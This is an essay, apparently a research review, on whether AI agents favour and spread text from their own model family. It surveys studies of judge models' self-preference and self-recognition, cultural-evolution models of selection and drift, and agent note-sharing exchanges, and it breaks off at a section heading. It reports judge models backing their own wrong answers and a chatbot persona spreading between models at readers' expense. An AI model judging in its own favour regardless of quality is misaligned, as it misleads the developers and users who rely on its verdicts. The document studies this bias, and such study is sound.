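# Do AI agents spread text from their own model family? Self-recognition, self-preference and selection among agents

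## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots that run on language models. Companies also use these models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and agents increasingly read text that other agents wrote. Models that grade writing often favour text they wrote themselves. Whether anything similar affects which text circulates among agents is a separate and harder question.

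Suppose a programming agent has to connect a shop's website to Stripe, a payment company. Before writing any code, it searches a shared store of notes by other agents and finds two that describe the same problem. When a program sends too many requests, Stripe replies with the code that normally means success and puts the error in the body of the message. (This example comes from *cq*, in which Mozilla.ai announced a store of this kind.) Both notes are correct, clear and about the same length. One comes from an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, the other from an agent that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The agent reading them also runs on Claude. Its team's memory file has room for one note, which the team's other agents will read and borrow from when they write their own.

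If the two notes are equally good, the agent should include the Claude note about half the time. The conjecture is that if agents accept, forward and reuse text from their own model family more readily than equally good text from other families, and most agents run on one family, then that family's style will spread among agents for reasons unrelated to quality. This would happen even if no agent intended to favour its own family or could recognise its text, because a slight preference for familiar phrasing would be enough.

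### Families, agents and judges

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as the GPT models, the Claude models or Alibaba's Qwen models. Members differ in size and age. Models can also be related in other ways. *Preference Leakage* (2025), a paper on judge models that are related to the model that supplied the training data, distinguishes three cases. The two can be the same model, one can have learned from the other's output, or they can just belong to the same series. An agent that favours notes by an exact copy of itself may be indifferent to notes by a smaller, older model in its family, and a model from another company that learned from GPT output might write like GPT without belonging to the GPT family.

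"Agent" has no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses working criteria instead of proposing one. To be included, a product had to operate with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals by breaking them into parts, change its surroundings through software tools, and handle loosely specified tasks. Conversing with a user was not enough. The conjecture needs only a looser definition, in which an agent is a language model that acts over several steps and, along the way, reads and writes text for other agents, tools or people.

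A judge is a language model used to score texts or choose between them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers use judges to rank models, select training examples for later models and guide other development decisions. It also distinguishes self-preference from family-conditioned preference. Self-preference is a judge's extra support for its own output, beyond what quality warrants. A judge that always picks its own answers over a much weaker rival's may simply be right, a problem that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds in early tests. The conjecture depends on family-conditioned preference, which is extra support for a text when judge and writer come from the same family, in a setting where no judge grades itself.

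The claim also requires this behavior in agents, and the same model can behave differently as an agent than as a judge. A judge returns a verdict to a researcher, and often nothing further happens to the text. An agent has to follow, store, quote or ignore what it reads.

### Who decides what to copy

In ordinary chatbot use, a person chooses which of one model's outputs reach another model, for example by pasting a useful or funny answer into a forum, a document or another chat window. When agents pass text directly to one another, the model that reads a text also determines whether it goes any further. Any consistent bias in the model's choices then affects which texts spread, with no human taste to offset it.

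Some real systems fall between the two arrangements. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a trial version of a knowledge exchange for coding agents in June. An agent searches the exchange before it starts work and drafts a post if it solves a problem that the exchange doesn't cover. Agents and developers who later try the same thing add votes and report what worked and what they had to change. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026), people must approve posts before they are published, and every contribution is tied to a human account. Mozilla.ai's store works similarly, but its public section is stricter. Any agent may read that section, but at launch only Mozilla.ai could add notes, according to *cq exchange*.

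So people check notes before approving them. They do much less afterwards, when a model can choose which of several approved notes to follow and which to confirm, and when confirmations raise a note's standing. In other systems, nobody checks the notes beforehand either. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki with no person relaying them.

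Some checks on quality remain even when no people are involved. A coding agent that follows a wrong note will usually find that its program fails, regardless of who wrote the note or how appealing its prose is. The conjecture is most plausible when several notes work equally well, or when the text is a plan, summary or piece of advice that won't be tested soon.

### Text as a replicator

In biology, a replicator is something whose features affect how many copies of itself it leaves. The essay *Persona Parasitology* applies this idea to the text behind the "spiral persona", a type of chatbot character, often given to mystical imagery, that spread between users and between models, partly because users posted text that could restart it elsewhere. The essay argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. How well the pattern spreads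 is then separate from what anyone intends, so the persona may be sincerely benign while the pattern spreads at its readers' expense. Once the pattern no longer needs people to transmit it, nothing selects against harm to people.

A house style is much milder than a parasite, but it too can spread without being useful, because readers may pass wording on for other reasons. *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (2021) gives a small demonstration that predates current agents. In its experiment, neural networks exchanged messages selectively while they learned to solve tasks. The networks had to be able to select among each other's messages to get both faithful copying and a continuing supply of new messages. The messages that flourished neither helped nor harmed the networks' learning.

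*Persona Parasitology* itself lists several weak points in the biological analogy. Patterns of text remix freely, so a "strain" has no stable line of descent, and developers replace models within months, so the models reading the text keep changing. Models can also reason about what they write, which could make adaptation faster and more deliberate than blind selection. These are serious problems for detailed predictions about parasites, but the conjecture about model families requires only text that varies, gets copied, and has features that affect the copying. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that populations of agents already meet these general conditions, with variation coming from different base models and prompts. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for human culture, where machines now help produce, transmit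 and select what circulates.

The fitness of a text is the average number of further copies or uses it gets per round of circulation, relative to rival texts. If a hundred agents read both Stripe notes, and 55 store the Claude note while 45 store the GPT note, the Claude note's fitness in that round is 55/45, or about 1.2 times its rival's. Fitness depends on the readers as well as the text, so a hundred GPT agents might favor the GPT note. Fitness also does not measure merit, because a note's accuracy raises it only as far as readers can detect accuracy and act on it.

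### Selection, rewriting and drift

If most of the notes in the store read like Claude's a year later, that would be weak evidence for the conjecture, because a style can become dominant in at least three ways.

The conjecture is that styles spread by selection, meaning that agents accept notes in one style more often than notes in another. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, trace the modern concept to the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who in 1981 used the mathematics of population genetics to describe how some cultural traits spread more than others.

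Rewriting can spread a model family's prose even if no agent prefers it. Agents often restate what they read instead of copying it word for word. If most agents run on Claude and each restates every note in its own style, the store fills up with Claude's prose even if every agent picks its sources at random. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) calls the general process convergent transformation and illustrates it with loanwords. Hawaiian speakers who adopt English words commonly turn b and f into p, r into l, and t, d, s, z, g and several other sounds into k. The borrowed words come to sound Hawaiian though nobody chose them for their sound.

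Acerbi and colleagues then simulated both selection and convergent transformation. They scattered 100 items over a square and replaced the whole population at every step. Under selection, each new item was based on whichever of two randomly drawn items was closer to the centre. Under convergent transformation, each new item was based on a single randomly drawn item, but tended to land closer to the centre than that item. Either process could produce a stable population, so identifying the cause requires other evidence, such as how closely each item resembles the one it came from.

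In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to this with language models. Each model in a chain received a text, produced its own version and passed that to the next. A bias too small to notice in one version can build up along the chain and pull the text towards what they call an attractor state. They found that this attraction was stronger for a text's toxicity than for its length.

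Scholars of human culture have argued over whether "attraction" should cover every directional process, including selection. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* recommends distinguishing that broad sense from a narrow one, in which attraction means the reshaping of content, as opposed to selection. The narrow sense is the useful one for agents, if only because reshaping and selection need different remedies. Requiring agents to forward notes word for word, for example, would stop rewriting but not selection.

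Drift is random change in how common a style is. Agents copy some notes and miss others, so in a small store a style can disappear or take over by luck. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calculates this effect for a related loop, in which simple text generators learn from a public body of text and publish back into it. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the generator draws a batch of M words at random, the chance that the batch lacks the word is (1 − p)^M. For a word with a share of one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% in a batch of a thousand words and about 1 in 22,000 in a batch of ten thousand. The word's share stays the same on average between rounds, since nothing favours or disfavours it. But if each batch replaces the old text entirely, a word that is missing from one batch cannot return.

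Riis treats publication, ranking and checking as selection acting on top of this drift. In code or mathematical proof, selection can depend on whether the result works. In open-ended prose, it may only reinforce patterns that people or institutions already favour, and a model family's style would be most likely to spread there.

A standard equation helps to keep the processes apart. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* uses it for variants of a language, and in its usual form it reads:

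dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ fⱼ xⱼ − φxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that holds variant i, fⱼ is the fitness of variant j, and qᵢⱼ is the probability that someone who learns from a holder of j ends up with i. The last term, in which φ is the average fitness, keeps the shares adding up to one. In the Stripe example, a preference for Claude's notes would affect f, while a habit of rewriting GPT notes in Claude's style would affect q. The equation leaves out drift because it assumes an infinite population.

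### Five conditions

For a family's style to spread in the way the conjecture proposes, five things have to hold together. Later sections test them against measurements.

1. Text carries marks of the family that produced it. These could be favourite words, layout, or something no person would notice, such as how predictable the text is to a related model. Without such marks only an outright label, such as a message header that names the writer's model, could tell the reader anything about the writer's family.

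2. Readers respond to the marks, and readers of different families respond differently. If every model liked Claude's prose equally well, that prose would still spread, but the cause would be a taste that all models share. Kinship between reader and writer would have nothing to do with it.

3. The response changes what agents accept and forward. A judge that gives its relatives an extra half point may, as an agent, still follow whichever note comes up first in the search results. A preference can be perfectly real in a scoring test and too weak to alter a single choice once other considerations come in.

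4. Agents pass text on largely unchanged. If they restate everything, the marks that won a note its place vanish at the next step and the advantage has nothing to ride on. The majority family's style may well take over anyway, through rewriting, and the conjecture would then look confirmed when its mechanism had done no work.

5. One family supplies most of the readers. Where two families are equally common and equally partial to their own, their leanings roughly cancel. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products in their index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, Gemini being Google's family. That is heavy concentration, but in three families, and nine of the products let customers choose among providers. A single majority is easier to find on a smaller scale. The agents that the software company HubSpot offers its business customers, for example, run only on OpenAI's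 models, so notes that circulate among them would meet readers from just one family.

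## Do models favour their own text when quality is equal?

Much of the later work on self-preference builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which investigated whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The experiment used 1,000 news articles from XSUM, where summaries are one sentence long, and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, where they are a few short lines. Each article came with a summary written by a person, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's small Llama 2 model each wrote another.

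In the main test, a model read an article and two summaries, one it had written and one by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary it preferred and another asked which it had written, and the model answered "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because order strongly affected the models' choices. When the summaries swapped places, Llama 2 chose the other summary 89% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and GPT-4 25%.

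GPT-4 clearly preferred its own summaries, scoring 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The evidence for the other two models was much weaker. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, so it slightly preferred other writers' summaries on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. GPT-4 was also better at recognising its own summaries, scoring 0.67 and 0.75, while the other two stayed close to 0.5.

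The preference shrank when the models saw one summary at a time and rated it from one to five. Converted to the same scale, GPT-4's self-preference score on XSUM was 0.60 against summaries by people, but only 0.51 against GPT-3.5's. Judging each note as it arrives, as an agent might, is closer to this test than to the side-by-side comparison.

To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. After training on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5's recognition score on that dataset rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.97. Both scores also rose on XSUM, which was not used in that training. The same training raised Llama 2's recognition score on CNN/DailyMail to 0.59 but left its preference score at 0.50.

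The researchers then looked for other explanations. Judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before the extra training, which is evidence against the idea that models recognise their own summaries only because they are better and that training had improved them further. To check whether any extra training inflates self-preference, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. In these copies, too, self-preference was higher where self-recognition was higher. In a further test, they attached the wrong author's name to each summary, which reversed GPT-4's preference on XSUM but barely changed it on CNN/DailyMail.

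However, a copy trained to pick its own summary may simply have learned to give that answer whatever the question, including a question about preference. The copies trained on length suggest this explanation. For example, after GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, it scored 0.17 on recognition and 0.19 on preference, presumably because it had learned to answer any question of this form by length. Panickssery and colleagues say that their results support the causal claim without fully validating it.

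The experiment also had no independent ratings of the summaries, so its evidence about quality is indirect. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's for 70% of articles, and GPT-3.5 picks its own for 40%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so for some articles each model prefers its own summary, and they can't both be right. The scores in the experiment followed this pattern, which is good evidence that some of the preference was undeserved but doesn't show how much.

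### Earned and unearned preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved from undeserved preference: mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families (Gemma is Google's family of openly available models) compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, which makes the judges comparable.

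The useful cases are those in which exactly one of the two answers is right. In these cases, the paper calls a judge's vote for its own answer "legitimate" if that answer is right and "harmful" if it is wrong. How well Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, performs depends on the measure. In mathematics, about 97% of its votes for itself were legitimate. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time.

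Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose the judge solved 95 of 100 problems that only one of the two models solved. If it votes for itself on all 95 and on four of the other five, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, or 96%. But it also votes for itself in 80% of the cases where its own answer is wrong.

When stronger judges got a mathematics or factual question wrong, they were more likely than weaker judges to favour their own answer, though they were wrong less often. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but it may have little to do with authorship. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well make the same mistake while checking it, and would then find the wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it.

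### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* introduces a control for this possibility. It works as follows:

1. Collect the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right.
2. Have the judge choose between those two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the rival's right answer, and have the judge choose again.
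4. Subtract the probability of a vote for the third model's answer from the probability of a vote for the judge's own. Average this difference over all the questions.

Suppose a judge backs its own wrong answers to three questions with probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, an average of 60%. It backs other models' wrong answers to the same questions with probabilities of 70%, 62% and 30%, an average of 54%. The control subtracts the second average from the first, so only 6 percentage points count as unearned self-preference, instead of the full 60%.

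Open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so an answer counts as "wrong" if other models judged it worse than the rival's. A panel of three models judged most of these tasks, and GPT-5 judged the news summaries.

The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen, Wei and colleagues. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured and left 10.4%. (The paper's abstract seems to reverse these figures, but its introduction, results and conclusion support this reading.) In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, the judge still favoured its own text by more than chance would readily explain.

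Judges varied widely around the average. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), voted for its own inferior answers to everyday requests 49.8% of the time, and for other models' inferior answers at almost exactly the same rate. It was in effect choosing at random, and a judge that chooses at random looks biased towards itself whenever its own answers are worse.

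The 72-billion-parameter model from the same series, by contrast, voted for its own wrong answers more often than for other models' wrong answers, by 20 points in mathematics, 19 on factual questions and 10 in programming. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on factual questions but not in mathematics. The self-preference that remains after the control is therefore concentrated in larger models and certain tasks. Strong models make few mistakes, so some of these figures rest on few cases, such as the 20 problems behind the 20-point excess in mathematics.

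On the original news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own, by 18 to 23 points. This isn't strong evidence that they disliked their own writing, because "inferior" means only that a summary lost to the same rival. The other model's summary could still be better than the judge's own. For GPT-4, the other summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Still, the best-known demonstration of self-preference can no longer count as evidence that models favour their own text when quality is equal.

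One proposed remedy is to have judges reason in writing before voting, which Chen, Wei and colleagues found made them back their own wrong answers less often. With the control in place, the benefit is inconsistent. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B showed no excess when it voted immediately, but an excess of 18 points when it reasoned first.

### Newer judges disagree in direction as well as size

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare answers of equal quality directly. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no other part, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts sorted a sample of deliberately difficult cases, and their groupings agreed with this rule for about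 80% of pairs.

Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model. It saw every pair in both orders, and the result counted as self-preference only if it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, the same model chose between equally good answers by two other models.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%.

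These differences may partly reflect how appealing each judge's writing is to models in general. The baseline treats each answer in a pair in turn as the one to be picked, so it equals about half the share of pairs in which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. It measures the judge's consistency and doesn't adjust for the general appeal of the judge's writing. If every model favours LongCat's prose, LongCat will beat its baseline without any special preference for its own text. Claude's negative result could likewise mean that most models, including Claude itself, find Claude's answers less appealing than the scores suggest.

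*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, avoids this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, that model's bias is two places. An answer's general appeal doesn't add to this measure, because the other judges rank it highly too.

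All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving up one place in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, which adds about 14 percentage points to the win rate. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of their rivals, while the other judges' rankings imply that they beat slightly under half.

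The results depend heavily on how bias is measured. The two Qwen models gave the weakest answers and beat only 30% and 19% of their rivals in their own rankings, so a simple count of wins would have shown no bias. Claude Opus 5 beat 99.4% of its rivals in its own rankings, but the other judges also put its answers near the top, so its bias was just under one place and had little room to be larger. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It presumably marked everyone's answers strictly.

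The bias persisted when Ansari and colleagues changed the test. On a sample of 100 questions, it averaged 1.26 places when judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. Showing judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names does not remove it.

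The study can't determine which judge is right. The doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so a model may sometimes have ranked its own answers more accurately than the other judges did. A model may also have a particular idea of a good answer, such as one that covers every possible diagnosis, and apply it both when it writes and when it judges. That would be enough to make agents spread text from their own model family, as conjectured.

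### When a program can check the result

Agents also have to decide whether to accept corrections to text they wrote. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist correct changes to their own drafts. The writing tasks had rules that a program can check, such as including a certain word or avoiding commas. When a draft broke a rule, Guey and Bougault found a small edit that, according to the program, fixed the problem without breaking any other rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family, which saw the draft without an author's name, also accepted or rejected the edit.

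Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, and outside models rejected 20.4%. If anything, the models were more willing to accept corrections to their own drafts, but the 5.1-point difference could be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out effects below about 13 points.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the result for any one family depends heavily on how strict its outside judges were. Author models from all four families rejected close to 15% of the edits, but the outside models' rate ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they read. The models were also modest, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because stronger models rarely break these rules.

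When models rejected edits to their own text, they cited a flaw in the edit in 38 of 39 cases and a preference for the original in only one, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one. One model objected that inserting a required name would ruin a limerick's rhyme scheme, a fault that the checking program couldn't detect.

This test is less like the Stripe example than the other tests are, because the model doesn't choose between two writers. But coding agents often deal with text that either meets a requirement or doesn't, and the results show no sign that authorship matters there.

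### What rewording does

If self-preference depends on surface style, rewording the text should remove it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style, either humorous or "attractive". They measured bias as the gap between the win rate a judge gave its own answers and the win rate a panel of other models gave the same answers. The gap fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models started with gaps of only 2 or 3 points, and these shrank too, but rewriting never removed the gap completely.

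Part of that fall may have a cause other than hiding the author's style, because the gap in this study includes bad judging as well as self-preference. A weak judge that votes at random gives itself half the votes, which looks like favouritism only if its answers deserve fewer than half. When one strong model rewrites both answers, it probably brings their quality closer together, so the apparent favouritism shrinks even if the judge votes as before. The same problem affects the study's finding that larger models are less biased. Larger models are better judges, so they agree more with the panel, but the control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* suggests that the bias left after accounting for bad judging is often greater in larger models.

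Mahbub and Feng (2025) made much smaller changes. For questions about long reading passages, they replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then became less likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. The edits had less effect on judges that hadn't written the text, so a loss of quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This increased self-preference. With no difference in style left, the judges apparently favoured the answer they agreed with, which was usually their own.

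Rewording is therefore a partial remedy at best. Putting both Stripe notes into neutral prose might remove the appeal of familiar phrasing. But if one note recommends the fix the reader would have chosen anyway, the reader may still prefer it, and models that share training may well choose the same fixes. Yang and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their judges compared answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models where it was substantial.

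### How large an effect is defensible

These studies measure different things, but most of their results convert to percentage points of choice. In the 54 results from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the average excess in favour of the judge's own text is about 3 points, or about 5 without the disputed news summaries. Among the 28 results that clearly favour the judge's own text, the median excess is about 9 points and the largest is 23. The 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested favour their own text by only about 2 points on average, because large positive and negative values nearly cancel.

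The medical study suggests a much larger effect. Its average of 1.22 places equals about 17 percentage points of win rate, ranging from 5 to 42. Its newer models or open-ended answers could make the bias stronger. But its comparison is also broader, because it counts every way in which a judge's standards happen to suit its own answers. The medical study and the replacement control have no judges in common, so their results can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the method.

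A reasonable working estimate is that a typical judge choosing between two equally good open-ended texts favours its own by 3 to 10 percentage points above an even split. In the Stripe example, the split would be between 53 to 47 and 60 to 40, giving the favoured note 1.13 to 1.5 times the fitness of the other. This is an average over models that differ widely, so it shouldn't be applied to a particular model without testing that model. GPT-5.6 Sol may be far above the range, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may favour other models' text. For text that a program can check, the best current estimate is zero self-preference, though this rests on one small study of weaker models.

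## Can models tell who wrote a text?

None of the biases described so far requires a model to identify who wrote the text it is reading. A model may favour its own notes because it prefers their phrasing or agrees with their advice. But a model that could identify a writer's family might favour text from its own family even when it did not prefer the phrasing, and without a visible label. Results from tests of this ability range from chance to nearly perfect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

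### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose a model reads 300 programs, 100 of which it wrote, and answers "mine" or "not mine" to each. If it always answers "not mine", it is right about the 200 programs by others, so its accuracy is 67% even though it recognised none of its own.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving the model's own texts and other writers' texts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own texts that the model claims + share of others' texts that it disowns)

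A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random. Here are three hypothetical models on the 300 programs:

| Behaviour | Own programs claimed | Others' programs disowned | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not mine" | 0 of 100 | 200 of 200 | 67% | 50% |
| Claims almost everything | 97 of 100 | 10 of 200 | 36% | 51% |
| Partly recognises its work | 60 of 100 | 150 of 200 | 70% | 67.5% |

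Judging by balanced accuracy, only the third model can tell the programs apart to any useful degree. Plain accuracy is misleading here because it ranks the first model almost level with the third and well above the second.

Real models often behave like the first two. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested five models on whether they had written short Python programs, a third of which were the model's own. GPT-5 claimed none of the programs in 1,668 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed at most 6%, and on one set of problems its accuracy was 65.7%, slightly lower than if it had always said no. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast claimed between 58% and 97%. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Only two of these results, both Grok's, remained clearly above chance after a correction for the number of tests.

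### Picking the best text, or the longest

A model that has to pick its own text from a pair can't answer that it wrote neither, but it may pick the better text instead of its own.

This happened in an early test by Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, which was modeled on the security questions that companies use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were supposed to reveal which model had answered. All the models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, each model tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

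When asked to pick out their own answers, weaker models generally chose those of stronger models. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The pattern barely changed when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred, so Claude's high score may not reflect recognition. On a few questions, some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because of a typical opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

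*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of each set. When asked whether they had written a text, most models were less than 90% accurate, which is the score for always answering "no". Accuracy alone is too strict a test, because a model that answered correctly for 80% of its own texts and 80% of the others would have real ability but still be only 80% accurate. The study also reports F1 scores, which are high only if a model claims most of its own texts and few others. That hypothetical model would have an F1 score of 44%, but none of the ten tested reached 30%.

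When the models chose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by random guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, they often treated GPT and Claude as the top tier and credited them with good writing. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released.

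In the code study, models relied on length to identify their own programs. Given two programs, Claude Haiku picked its own 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, which writes shorter programs, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5, which usually writes longer ones. Across 14 such pairings, success closely tracked how often the model's own program was the longer one (correlation 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Most of the models seem to have picked the longer, better documented program as theirs.

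Models could also tell two styles apart but attribute them to the wrong models. GPT-5.3-Codex was told that one program in each pair came from Claude Opus 4.6 and the other from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but it correctly identified Claude's only 8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so it must have detected some difference. It may have relied on a stereotype of Claude, because Claude Haiku nearly always includes a written description in its programs, while Opus 4.6 almost never did in this test. An agent trying to favour Claude's code on this basis would usually have chosen Gemini's.

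Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the comments and descriptions, renamed the variables and standardised the layout, without changing what the programs did. When they retested twelve results, ten were close to chance, and the other two reflected a remaining difference in length. GPT-5's success against Grok, for example, fell from 82% to 45%. The stripped programs still carried marks of the model that wrote them, which the models didn't use but a simple classifier trained on labelled examples could. It told GPT-5's programs from other models' 93% to 96% of the time.

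The study also tested self-preference by asking models which of two programs was better, without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini, which wrote neither program, chose Haiku's 63% of the time when judging the same pairs. This 12-point gap was the only clear self-preference in the four pairings, and it disappeared when the researchers stripped the code. It seems to have been mostly a preference for documented code, since Haiku also tended to choose the documented program when it judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's. Agents running on Haiku could still spread Haiku's code because of this preference, but they would also favor code from any other model that documents it.

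### Newer models know the largest developers' styles

The strongest evidence for recognition comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Five recent models read each text by itself and named the model that wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Naming the developer amounts to naming the model family.

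| Reader | Right developer, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right developer, texts by the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first column could mislead in the same way as raw accuracy. Sol recognised 83% of OpenAI's texts, but it named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text. Fable 5.2 also overused those two names, and was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI. But most of the texts came from other developers, so even a modest rate of false attributions produces many errors. The figures imply that Fable wrongly attributed about 13% of other developers' texts to Anthropic and about 21% to OpenAI. Its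 balanced accuracy would then be about 93% for Anthropic and 90% for OpenAI, far above anything in the code study.

The models also listed the features behind their verdicts, and the three strongest readers largely agreed on them:

- GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and likes aphorisms. It uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list.
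- Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. It puts spaces around its dashes.
- Gemini piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and invents named sources for its news articles. It mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

A model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, but other readers can check the features it mentions. Some of these features would appear even in a short note, but there is little room for wit or charity towards opponents in two plain descriptions of how Stripe reports errors.

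None of the three strongest readers did better on texts from its own developer than on texts from the other two. Fable 5.2 missed a few of Claude's texts and none of OpenAI's or Google's. It seems to recognize well-known models by their style, with no special insight into its own writing.

### Why the results differ

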